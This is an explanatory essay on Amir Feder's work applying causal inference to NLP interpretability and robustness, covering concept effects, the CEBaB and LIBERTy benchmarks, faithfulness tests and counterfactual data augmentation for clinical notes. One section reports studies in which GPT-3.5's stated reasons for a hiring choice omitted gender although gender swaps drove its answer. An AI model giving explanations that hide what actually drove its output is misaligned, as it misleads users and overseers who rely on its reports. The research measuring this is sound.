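# Amir Feder on what causal methods offer interpretability and robustness

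## Feder's position and the causal ideas behind it

Amir Feder is a machine learning researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He works on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text. Feder completed a PhD at the Technion in Haifa under Roi Reichart, then was a postdoctoral fellow with David Blei at Columbia University while also holding a visiting post at Google Research.

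Feder's research starts from a weakness in how language models learn. Text classifiers and large language models (LLMs) pick up whatever patterns in their training text help predict the right answer, even if those patterns have nothing to do with why the answer is right. Feder holds that models built this way are fragile and hard to interpret, and that causal reasoning can help with both problems.

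Feder states the view most compactly in a talk, "Causally-driven ML for Text", given twice in December 2023. In the abstract that Benaim (2023) circulated at the Hebrew University, Feder grants that models trained on correlations have been successful but criticizes them on two counts. They rely on shortcuts, links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere, so they make errors out of distribution, on data that differ systematically from the training data. They also represent text in a form that people cannot interpret, which leaves them "unsuitable for scientific inquiry". In this abstract, Feder proposes to reduce the reliance on shortcuts. In the abstract in Bar-Ilan University's *Causally-driven ML for Text* (2023), Feder promises methods that "remove" it, which is much harder to show.

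In a Cambridge seminar on *CausaLM*, Feder (2021) objected that existing tools for finding unwanted biases in a model "do not distinguish between correlation and causation".

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey by 13 authors published in a journal in 2022, presents a broader and more careful version of this argument. They argue that closer ties between causal inference and NLP could serve both social scientists, who want to measure how texts affect people, and NLP researchers, who want models they can rely on. They call the work on robust and explainable prediction "nascent". In closing, they put the most stress on the advantage that causal methodology "forces practitioners to explicate their assumptions". This benefit is modest but probably the safest of those they claim, because even when an assumption turns out to be false, critics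 can see which one to challenge.

### Interventions, counterfactuals, confounders and graphs

Feder and colleagues explain the basic ideas with the example of an online forum where users can show a female or male icon beside their posts. The people who run the forum notice that posts with the female icon get fewer likes and want to know whether the icon causes the difference.

Counting likes on posts that happen to carry the female icon is observation. An *intervention* sets the variable to a chosen value, such as by placing the female icon on a post regardless of who wrote it or what it is about. This is written do(icon = female). The two can give quite different answers because, under observation, authors choose their own icons, and authors who choose different icons may also write differently.

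A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same post under the other icon. Let T = 1 for the female icon and T = 0 for the male one, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the likes the post would get in each case. The effect on that post is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because a post carries only one icon at a time. Researchers therefore usually estimate the average effect over many posts instead, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], called the average treatment effect. When the thing that varies is a property of a text, which this literature calls a *concept*, the counterfactual is the text the author would have written if that concept had been different and everything not caused by it had stayed the same.

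A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, posts about childbirth may carry the female icon more often, and a general audience may like them less. Topic would then produce a gap in likes between posts with the female icon and those without it, even if no reader looked at the icon.

A *causal graph* represents such assumptions as arrows between variables. Here, arrows run from topic to icon and likes, and from icon to likes. An arrow means only that one variable may cause the other. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption because it rules out an effect, and much of any argument over a causal study is about missing arrows.

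### Three assumptions

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems. With observational data alone, researchers can recover an average effect only by making assumptions, and Feder and colleagues set out three.

*Ignorability* means that the icon a post carries is statistically independent of the likes it would get under either icon. Assigning each post's icon by coin flip guarantees this. Suppose instead that the male icon is the default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write more popular posts. Posts with the female icon would then get extra likes even if the icon had no effect. Researchers can adjust for such a confounder if they have measured it, because ignorability then needs to hold only among posts with the same values of the measured variables X. They cannot determine from the data whether X includes every confounder.

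*Positivity* means that every kind of post has some chance of carrying either icon:

0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x.

If every post about childbirth carried the female icon, there would be no childbirth posts with the male icon to compare them with.

*Consistency* means that the number of likes a post gets with its icon is the number it would have got if someone had assigned it that icon. This fails if red and blue female icons have different effects and nobody recorded the colour. Randomly assigning "female" or "male" does not fix the problem, because the colour is still unspecified.

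Under these assumptions a quantity about imaginary posts equals one that researchers can compute from real posts:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y | T = a, X = x]

The formula groups posts with the same values of X, averages the likes for icon a within each group, and weights each group's average by the group's share of all posts. Doing this for both icons and subtracting gives the average effect.

Positivity is hard to satisfy with text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026), which Feder co-wrote, studies cases in which the treatment is a feature of the text itself, such as an aspect of speech that makes a comment at a council meeting sound civil. One way to hold the rest of the comment fixed is to adjust for an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. But a good embedding also encodes the treatment, so the probability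 of treatment given the embedding is 0 or 1, and no comparable comments remain. A weak embedding avoids this problem but fails to control for confounders. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the information about the treatment from the embedding before estimating the effect. In semi-synthetic simulations, this gave consistently better estimates than adjusting for the full embedding.

### The causal concept effect

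The forum's managers want to know how a text affects its readers. The same causal framework applies when the "reader" is a classifier, but the comparison is easier to make. Feder and colleagues point out that the causal system under study is now the predictor itself. Anyone can run a model on two versions of a text and compare the outputs, whereas the managers can't show the same post to the same audience under two icons. It is still difficult to produce the second version of the text.

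Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a measure. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier with output f(X) on input X,

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)].

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is an average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the model's output as the outcome. It averages over inputs from some generating process, so the same classifier can have a different CaCE on a different population of texts. The effect for a single text is called the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE).

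Take the do-operators out and the formula becomes a plain comparison of averages, E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0], which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp and use as a baseline. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a classifier scores restaurant reviews by the rule

score = 1 + 2 × (good service) + 1 × (quiet room),

where each bracket is 1 if the review describes that quality and 0 if it does not. Food plays no part in the score. Well-run restaurants, however, tend to have good food and good service together, so good service appears in 80% of the reviews that praise the food and in 20% of those that complain about it. Quietness is independent of everything else.

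Reviews of good food then score on average 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 points more than reviews of bad food.

| Concept | Difference in average score | True effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | 2.0 | 2 |
| Good food | 1.2 | 0 |
| Quiet room | 1.0 | 1 |

An analyst who compared averages would report that food affects this classifier more than quietness does, when food has no effect on it. The arithmetic would be correct, and a larger sample would not change the answer. Management is the confounder, and it leads the analyst to attribute the effect of service to food.

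The adjustment formula from the previous section corrects the mistake. Among reviews with the same quality of service, those that praise the food and those that criticise it have the same average score, so the weighted difference is 0. The calculation is possible only because a fifth of the bad-food reviews mention good service. If food and service had always been good or bad together, positivity would have failed and the data could not have shown their separate effects.

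It also depends on the graph. Suppose good food itself improved the service, say because contented guests put the waiters in a better mood. An intervention on food would then also change service, and if the whole association arose in that way, the effect of food on the score would be 1.2. The table of averages would be the same either way. Choosing between the two graphs takes knowledge about restaurants from outside the data, and Feder and colleagues want researchers to write down assumptions of this kind.

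### What the 2019 experiments found

Goyal and colleagues worked with images, where they could control the confounding exactly. Their motivating example is a set of street photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together. A classifier may detect bicycles well without using the cars, so editing the cars out barely changes its output. An explanation method may still report "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle".

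To test this, they generated pictures of single bars, each horizontal or vertical and red or green, and trained networks to identify the orientation. Because they could redraw any bar in the other colour without changing anything else, they knew the true CaCE of colour. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer whichever colour a bar had, so the CaCE was zero. But TCAV, a concept-based explanation method, gave colour a score of 1.0. Been Kim, one of the paper's four authors, had introduced TCAV with other researchers the year before.

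ConExp is easier to compare with the true effect than TCAV, whose scores are not differences in a classifier's output. On a mildly biased dataset, where 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars were red, the true effect was again 0.00, but ConExp gave 0.21 because colour and orientation were correlated in the data. If the two classes are equally large, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so the average outputs of a classifier that is always right differ by 0.2 between the colours, whether or not it uses colour.

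When the bias reached 99% against 1%, the network did depend on colour, with a true effect of 0.58, but the ConExp estimate was 1.00. Comparing averages thus exaggerated the role of colour both when the network used it and when it did not.

Most concepts can't be changed in an image as easily as a bar can be redrawn. Goyal and colleagues concede that nobody knows the full causal graph behind natural images, so the standard adjustment can't be used with any confidence. Instead, they trained a generative model, a variational autoencoder (VAE), to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept, and averaged the change in the classifier's output. On the bars, sampling pairs from scratch gave an estimate of 0.59, close to the true effect of 0.58. A variant that starts from a real image and generates its counterpart did much worse, giving 0.30 in that case and 0.04 in another where the true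 effect was 0.39.

On photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, the from-scratch estimates stayed within about 0.06 of the true effects, while ConExp overestimated them every time. On photographs of celebrities, no true value existed, so Goyal and colleagues had to compare their estimates for blonde hair with those from another image generator, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known answer.

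They acknowledge that the VAE learns from the same confounded data as the classifier and may add cars when it is supposed to add bicycles. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is not true of concepts that exclude each other. So the paper establishes quite firmly that correlational scores can mislead, but it shows only in a few controlled settings that a better measure is possible.

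### Where the disagreements lie

The first dispute is over whether an explanation that measures only correlation can be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what drove the model's output. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Reichart's group at the Technion, assumes that faithful explanations need causal evidence. The restaurant example was built to show why this might be right. In a milder version, where good service appeared in 60% of good-food reviews and 40% of bad-food ones, the spurious effect of food would fall to 0.4 and a comparison of averages would rank all three concepts correctly. How often real data resemble the harsher version is an empirical question. More sophisticated methods may not help, since on *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, most of the methods tested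 could not beat a simple baseline.

Feder and colleagues also think causal knowledge can make models more robust, because knowing which correlations are spurious, such as one between a hospital's writing style and its patients' diagnoses, can help researchers train models that don't rely on them. The coloured bars give some reason for doubt, however, since at 90% bias the network stopped depending on colour without causal guidance, given enough data.

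The last dispute is over whether to explain a model through concepts that people can name or through the network's internal mechanisms. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues accept that research on neurons and circuits is valuable as science, but think it often does not match the explanations that a model's users and overseers need. Feder's own recent work has elements of both approaches. Feldman and colleagues produce their altered texts by intervening inside a language model, on the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features, many of which people can interpret.

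## Can an explanation be faithful if it measures only correlation?

An explanation that measures only correlation can be faithful if the concept varies independently of everything else in the texts, as quietness did in the restaurant example. But the scores don't show whether this condition holds, so the dispute is over how often it fails and whether causal methods do better in those cases.

### The case for probes and attribution scores

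A *probe* is a small classifier used to predict a concept from a network's internal activations. If it succeeds, the network encodes the concept in those activations. An *attribution score* estimates how much each word or concept contributed to an output, often from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with small changes in the input.

Both methods take little compute, and neither needs a causal graph, which is an advantage because a method that relies on a graph can go wrong when the graph is wrong. Unlike comparing outputs, a probe can also show whether a hiring model holds any information about applicants' gender, which someone may want to know in order to remove it.

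Gradients also describe how the model responds to a change in its input, which is already a causal fact about the model. *CEBaB* acknowledges that integrated gradients, one gradient method, has "a natural causal interpretation" because it compares an input with a baseline input. But it is hard to get from words and activations to a concept such as good service, which reviewers can express in many ways.

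Gat, Calderon, Feder and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* that a model can encode a feature without using it. A sentiment classifier may encode a reviewer's dialect, and a probe will detect it even if the dialect never affects the predicted rating. Similarly, in the 2019 coloured-bars experiment, TCAV gave its top score to a colour that the network ignored.

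### Order-faithfulness and its theorem

Gat and colleagues propose a minimum standard. An explanation method S is *order-faithful* if, for any two changes of concept C₁ and C₂,

E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] if and only if CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂).

The expectation is over datasets drawn from the same process. The scores must put the concepts in the right order, but they need not be accurate or even proportional to the true effects. The right order is enough for many practical purposes, such as checking whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender than to experience. The comparison of averages in the restaurant example fails this standard because it ranks food above quietness.

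Gat and colleagues then prove a theorem with two halves. One half is that explanations based on "approximated counterfactuals" are always order-faithful. Their appendix defines an approximated counterfactual as a text x̃ that satisfies

f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0,

where x* is the true counterfactual text and f is the model. In words, the model's output on the substitute text may be wrong in any single case, but the errors must average out to zero. If they do, the average estimated effect equals the CaCE, and the ranking follows immediately. The definition does nearly all the work.

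Gat and colleagues do not prove that any actual method meets this definition. An LLM's rewrites fail it if the LLM keeps making the same kind of mistake. In one example, they asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough in a patient's message and told it that a cough can affect a sore throat. GPT-4 sometimes softened the sore throat too and sometimes ignored the possible effect, and they concede that LLMs may get the frequency of such side effects wrong. Averaging over many rewrites reduces random error but does not remove a consistent bias. Matched texts, real texts chosen for their similarity to the original, differ from the true counterfactual in many ways. Those differences average out only if they are unrelated to the concept, which is the ignorability assumption again.

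The other half of the theorem covers non-causal methods, which are functions of only the recorded texts, the model's outputs on them and the values of the concept. Any data-generating process can be modified slightly so that, for some model and some pair of concept changes, such a method ranks the two changes in the wrong order.

The proof is a neat trick. Suppose the method correctly ranks C₁ above C₂, and their true effects differ by d. Add a hidden variable C₀ that causes C₁, arranged so that C₀ = 0 exactly when C₁ = c₁, and replace the model f with

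f′ = f + 2d·1[C₁ = c₁] − 2d·1[C₀ = 0],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the recorded data the two extra terms always cancel, so f′ gives the same outputs as f and the method returns the same scores. But an intervention that moves C₁ away from c₁ removes only the first term. The effect of C₁ therefore falls by 2d, which puts it below that of C₂. (The published proof has these two signs the other way round, which would raise the effect. Swapping them repairs it.)

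The theorem shows that no purely observational method is reliable in every possible world, but not that such methods usually fail or that they fail on ordinary reviews. The abstract therefore goes too far in calling approximate counterfactuals "required" for faithful explanations. The introduction's claim that non-causal methods "can occasionally fall short" is about right. The construction is also rather artificial, since f′ depends on a hidden variable that need not appear in the text.

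The definition of a non-causal method is broad enough to include matching. Matching compares outputs on existing texts, so it would return the same scores for f and f′ and make the same mistake. Only running the model on newly altered inputs would reveal the difference. Whether matching counts as causal therefore depends on whether its assumptions hold in the data, and checking them requires experiments.

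### Testing explanations against human edits

Feder and seven co-authors built *CEBaB* to run such experiments. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to edit them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had made the intended change.

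Subtracting a classifier's output on one version of a review from its output on the other gives an estimate of the ICaCE. The benchmark's main metric, *ICaCE-Error*, is the average distance between this estimate and the effect an explanation method predicts. The team measured distance in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the effects, norm difference compares only their size, and L2 distance reflects both.

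They tested six methods. ConExp is the plain comparison of averages. TCAV and ConceptSHAP score concepts from the model's internal activations. INLP deletes the directions in those activations that reveal a concept. S-Learner fits a simple regression from all the concept labels to the model's output, then changes one label. CausaLM, Feder's own earlier method, trains a second version of the language model that lacks the concept. These are the errors for BERT, a widely used 2018 language model, when predicting one to five stars (lower is better):

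| Method | Direction (cosine) | Size (norm difference) | Both (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ConExp | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Only S-Learner and INLP matched or beat the baseline on any of the three measures. CausaLM did worse than the baseline on all three, and it estimated the size of effects no better than a random guess. This was a hard test for CausaLM because it was designed to estimate average effects, and it can only simulate removing a concept, not changing its value, such as from bad food to good food.

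The table doesn't show that causal methods failed, though, because the baseline and S-Learner both adjust for the other three aspects. The baseline does so through a rough form of matching. It randomly picks another real review with the aspect values the edited review should have, and uses it in place of the counterfactual. Both methods also had information that several rivals lacked, the direction of the change and predicted labels for every aspect, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of causal reasoning.

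Correlation also sometimes did better than the headline result suggests. When the classifiers only had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, ConExp had the lowest cosine error for all four models tested, narrowly ahead of S-Learner. This is probably because good food, good service and pleasant surroundings all raise ratings, so confounding between them exaggerates their effects without reversing them.

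### LLM rewrites and learned matching

Gat and colleagues used the same benchmark to test two ways of approximating counterfactuals. In the first, an LLM rewrites the review. The prompt specifies which concept to change and, based on the analyst's causal graph, which confounders to hold fixed.

The second method is a more careful form of matching. It trains an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, to place a review closest to its LLM-written counterfactuals. Real reviews with the right concept values should come next, then rewrites that changed the wrong concept, and last real reviews with the wrong values. The LLM is needed only for training. To explain a new prediction, the method finds the nearest real review with the desired value of the concept.

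The experiments covered 24 interventions, six for each of the four aspects, on five classifiers: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2. Averaged over the three distances, the error was 0.32 for ChatGPT with instructions alone, 0.30 for ChatGPT with three examples added, and 0.28 for T5, a much smaller model trained on the crowdworkers' edits. The error was 0.52 for the new matching method, 0.58 for the old baseline and 0.66 for a random match.

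Matching explained 100 predictions in 0.27 seconds, while using ChatGPT took about 245 seconds, roughly 900 times as long. Every method improved with ten matches or rewrites instead of one, but the new matching method's lead over the old baseline narrowed, with errors of 0.46 and 0.49. Even ten random matches, with an error of 0.54, beat a single match from the old baseline, so a good part of the measured error was noise.

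The result comes from models of 2023 and earlier explaining short reviews. It also depends on treating the crowdworkers' edits as the truth, which may have favored T5, the top-ranked model, because it had learned to edit reviews from those same crowdworkers.

### LIBERTy: a benchmark with a known causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that human-written counterfactuals are an imperfect proxy, because an editor changes as few words as possible, while a real change in the world would also alter other parts of the text. Feder is not an author, but Calderon and Reichart worked on both papers.

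They therefore write the causal model themselves. Equations compute each concept's value from its causes and random noise, and GPT-4o turns the values into a text, using a randomly chosen persona and a template based on real writing. To make a counterfactual, they keep the noise, persona and template, change one concept, recompute everything downstream and have GPT-4o write the text again with its randomness switched off. In the dataset of job applications, for example, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience. The other datasets are interviews with nurses about workplace violence and descriptions of symptoms in the style of a medical forum. Each has at least eight concepts and texts of over 300 words on average.

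Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models, including GPT-4o, and reported two scores. One is the average of the same three distances. The other turns order-faithfulness into a number: the share of comparisons between two concept changes in which the explanation and the true effects agree on which is larger. On the error measure, the ranking from *CEBaB* turned almost upside down:

| Method | Error on *CEBaB* | Error on *LIBERTy* | Order-faithfulness on *LIBERTy* |
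|---|---|---|---|
| LLM rewrites | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The *CEBaB* figures use a single rewrite or match, and the rewrites use no examples. The texts and models differ, so only the order within each column is comparable. An order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about what random guessing would give if no effects were tied.

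Toker and colleagues plausibly explain that LLMs edit texts much as crowdworkers do, so *CEBaB* rewarded imitation of human editing. An LLM told only that education may change with gender still has to guess how much, whereas a matched application comes from the process that determines the answer. But their benchmark also favors matching, because its causal model has no hidden confounder that could bias the results. The winning encoder's error was also much lower when explaining a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier (0.16) than when explaining GPT-4o (0.48).

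The winning method uses no causal graph and never runs the explained model on a new text, so it is non-causal by the definition in the 2023 theorem. It still put about three-quarters of the comparisons in the right order. LEACE, which erases a concept from the model's activations, scored 0.46 on the symptoms data, the only data it could be tested on. Careful use of observational data can evidently produce largely faithful explanations, but not completely faithful ones. For GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, work experience, education and race had the largest true effects, but both the best matching method and the LLM rewrites left race out of their top three.

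### Testing the reasons that LLMs give

Researchers can also ask an LLM why it gave an answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use concept effects to check the reply. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the candidate now described as a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

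Their method generalises this test. A second LLM lists the concepts in a question and writes versions with each one changed or removed. The researchers sample 50 answers to each version, measure how much the distribution of answers shifts, and count how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. They define faithfulness as the correlation between these two quantities across concepts.

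On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The intervals are too wide to rank the models (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the stereotype questions, 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), but individual cases are informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. Both GPT models declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, which left the question at least as ambiguous, both models often picked the man who had asked for help.

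Matton and colleagues use LLM rewrites, which did badly on *LIBERTy*. But their definition of an effect holds every other concept fixed, so a minimal edit is closer to what they need. The definition also assumes that each concept can change without the others, and they acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

Models also struggle to write counterfactuals for their own answers. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to alter a question so that their answer would change to a given target. On school mathematics problems, most models hit the target less than 10% of the time. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when models succeed, they tend to make a larger change than necessary, which reveals little about how small a change would have flipped the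 decision.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. Reading an LLM's explanations made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting its answers to related questions, and for the best LLMs, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports gains for human readers too, but the size of the gains depended on how the researchers constructed the related questions. These findings are compatible with Matton's, because an explanation can help with prediction by mentioning several real influences and still omit the one that a job applicant would most want to know about.

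Researchers have not yet agreed on a test for faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing measures do not suit self-explanations, partly because an LLM's answers vary from run to run. Matton's repeated sampling partly addresses this problem. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the causal test as a training signal, rewarding a model for mentioning inserted text if and only if that text changed the decision.

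### The list of concepts and the graph

All of these tests can rank only the concepts someone has listed. If a classifier gives long reviews lower ratings, an explanation could rank food, service, ambiance and noise perfectly and still fail to show that length matters. Matton and colleagues have an LLM write the list, which saves labour but does not guarantee completeness.

The graph determines which effect a method estimates. In the patient's message, holding the sore throat fixed gives the direct effect of the cough on a diagnostic model, while letting it change with the cough gives the total effect. An analyst who leaves out the arrow from cough to throat will report the direct effect and believe it is the total. Gat and colleagues accept that their methods need a correct graph, say that building one is worth the effort in medicine, and expect the work to become more automatic. Toker and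 colleagues could check their results because they had written the graph themselves. A hospital that applied the same methods to real patients' messages would have to give medical reasons for each arrow.

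## Does causal knowledge make language models more robust?

In their survey, Feder and colleagues illustrate the problem of robustness with a medical example. A research centre wants to detect a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, from patient records collected from several hospitals. Some hospitals see the condition more often than others because of their location or speciality, and each has its own writing style, such as standard text at the top of every record. A classifier trained on the pooled records learns to use these styles because they identify the hospital, which helps predict the diagnosis. Its accuracy falls at hospitals outside the training data, and an analysis shows that it gives weight to formatting markers.

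In causal terms, a spurious correlation arises when some factor Z, here the hospital, carries information about both the text X and the label Y in the training data, and Y and Z depend on each other in a way that may not hold elsewhere. A link can vary from place to place without being spurious. The word "boring" may count more against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but Feder and colleagues don't call it a shortcut, because being boring is a reason for the bad review.

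An *invariance test* changes something that should not affect the prediction, such as rewriting a patient's record in another hospital's style without changing the condition it describes, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that alters the correct answer, such as editing a record of pneumonia so that the patient no longer has it, and checks that the prediction changes too. A classifier that relies only on style fails both tests. Researchers need both because a classifier that gave every patient the same diagnosis would pass any invariance test.

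### Counterfactual texts and statistical conditions

One remedy is to add the altered texts to the training data. If each record appears in every hospital's style with the same diagnosis, style no longer helps predict the diagnosis. Researchers can also penalize differences between the classifier's predictions for two versions of a record, |f(X(z)) − f(X(z′))|, where f is the classifier and X(z) is the record as hospital z would have written it.

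Even careful human editors can't always say what the altered text should be. Feder and colleagues give the example of changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on the causal graph, specifically on whether the country affects what the author writes about or only the spelling.

The other remedy needs no new texts, only a note of which hospital each record came from. Researchers derive from the causal graph a statistical condition that every invariant classifier must satisfy, and penalise the classifier in training for violating it. The condition depends on the direction of the arrow between text and label. A diagnosis causes the text, because the physician writes the record on the basis of it. Predictions must then be independent of the hospital given the diagnosis:

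f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

The classifier must flag the same share of patients with pneumonia at every hospital, and the share of patients without pneumonia that it flags must also be the same everywhere. It may still flag more patients overall at hospitals where pneumonia is more common, as an accurate classifier should.

In content moderation, the text causes the label, since a moderator reads a comment and then judges it. An invariant classifier uses only the parts of the comment that Z does not affect, and in this graph those parts are unrelated to Z. Its predictions must therefore be unconditionally independent of Z, f(X) ⊥ Z. Getting the causal direction wrong would do real damage here, because imposing this condition on the hospitals would force the classifier to flag the same share of patients where pneumonia is common as where it is rare.

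Every invariant classifier satisfies the right condition, but so do some classifiers that aren't invariant. Suppose a classifier gets clear cases right, and in unclear cases flags older patients if the record is in hospital A's style and younger patients if it is in hospital B's. If half of the unclear cases at each hospital are older patients, whatever the diagnosis, the classifier flags the same share at both and meets the condition exactly. Yet every patient with an unclear case would have got the opposite answer if the other hospital had written the record. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that imposing such conditions increases invariance in practice and improves accuracy on new data.

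### Rewriting clinical notes

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) tried the first remedy on real clinical notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. They treat writing style as a trait of the individual caregiver. Hospitals direct patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's style can indicate the diagnosis. Their method, CATO, estimates how each note would have read if a different caregiver had written it and trains the classifier on all the versions.

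They prove that the best classifier for data in which caregivers and diagnoses are unrelated is equally accurate at a new hospital, whichever caregivers see whichever diagnoses there. They also prove that no other classifier does better in the worst case. The proof assumes that one can extract all the information relevant to the diagnosis from a note, without the caregiver's style.

A simpler way to aim for the same classifier is to give rare combinations of caregiver and diagnosis more weight in training. If two diagnoses are equally common and each of two caregivers sees 90% of the patients with a different one, the weights are 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 for the common combinations and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the rare ones. Each rare note then counts nine times as much as a common one, so chance features of a few notes can sway the result. Rewriting the notes avoids this problem, but the estimated notes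 differ from the ones caregivers would have written, and more data does not shrink that error. In simulations with 600 training examples, augmentation beat reweighting even when the altered examples moved only about a fifth of the way towards the other caregiver's style. Reweighting did better once the training set was large enough.

To estimate the missing notes, the team borrowed a technique from economics called difference-in-differences. During a hospital stay, caregivers write progress notes and then a discharge summary. To guess how caregiver c would have summarised patient i's stay, CATO finds a similar patient j, with the same first caregiver and similar medications and lab results, whose summary c did write. It then adds the change between patient j's two notes to patient i's earlier note:

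x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre).

Each x is an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so the sum is ordinary addition. The formula is right only if the two patients' notes would have changed in the same way under caregiver c. This is a strong assumption, because the change also reflects whatever happened to patient j in between.

The team used PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical abstracts, as the classifier. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a collection of over two million notes from one Boston hospital, and tested it on notes from other institutions. When the task was finding clinical conditions in those outside notes, CATO improved precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 over ordinary training, and it beat reweighting and three other robustness methods. Asking an LLM for more examples without causal guidance helped most on notes from the original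 hospital, but on outside notes it helped less than any of the robustness methods.

The gain was smaller on a third task, finding private details left in notes after names and addresses had been removed. Ordinary training had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.3 at the original hospital and 66.9 elsewhere. CATO scored 71.9 elsewhere and reweighting 70.0. CATO recovered about 40% of the drop, which is closer to Feder's more cautious promise to reduce reliance on shortcuts than to the promise to remove it. Some of the remaining drop may have other causes, such as differences between the patients.

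They also built a shortcut into the restaurant reviews of *CEBaB*, altering the data so that whether a review mentioned food had a correlation of 0.72 with its rating. GPT-4 rewrote the reviews, and the classifier was a logistic regression on word counts.

| Training | Accuracy, original reviews | Accuracy, shortcut added | Texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0 |
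| Rewrites in the style of a random review | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1,000 |
| Rewrites in the style of a review with the same ratings | 0.84 | 0.70 | 926 |
| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 | 2,537 |

CATO added more than twice as many texts as the other rewriting methods, so the table does not show how much choosing them causally helped. But quantity alone can't explain the result, because adding a thousand badly chosen rewrites made the classifier worse.

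### Calibration and toxicity filters

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, impose a different statistical condition, which is that the classifier must be calibrated at every hospital. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of illness, 90% are ill. If 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier is probably using features whose relation to illness varies between hospitals. When a classifier is calibrated at every hospital, knowing which hospital a patient attends adds no information about the diagnosis beyond the classifier's prediction.

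For linear classifiers with normally distributed features, they prove that a classifier calibrated in enough environments (here, hospitals) must give every spurious feature zero weight. This takes more than twice as many environments as spurious features, so a hundred spurious style features would require over two hundred hospitals. They present the theorem as motivation for their method, since it doesn't cover deep networks or limited samples.

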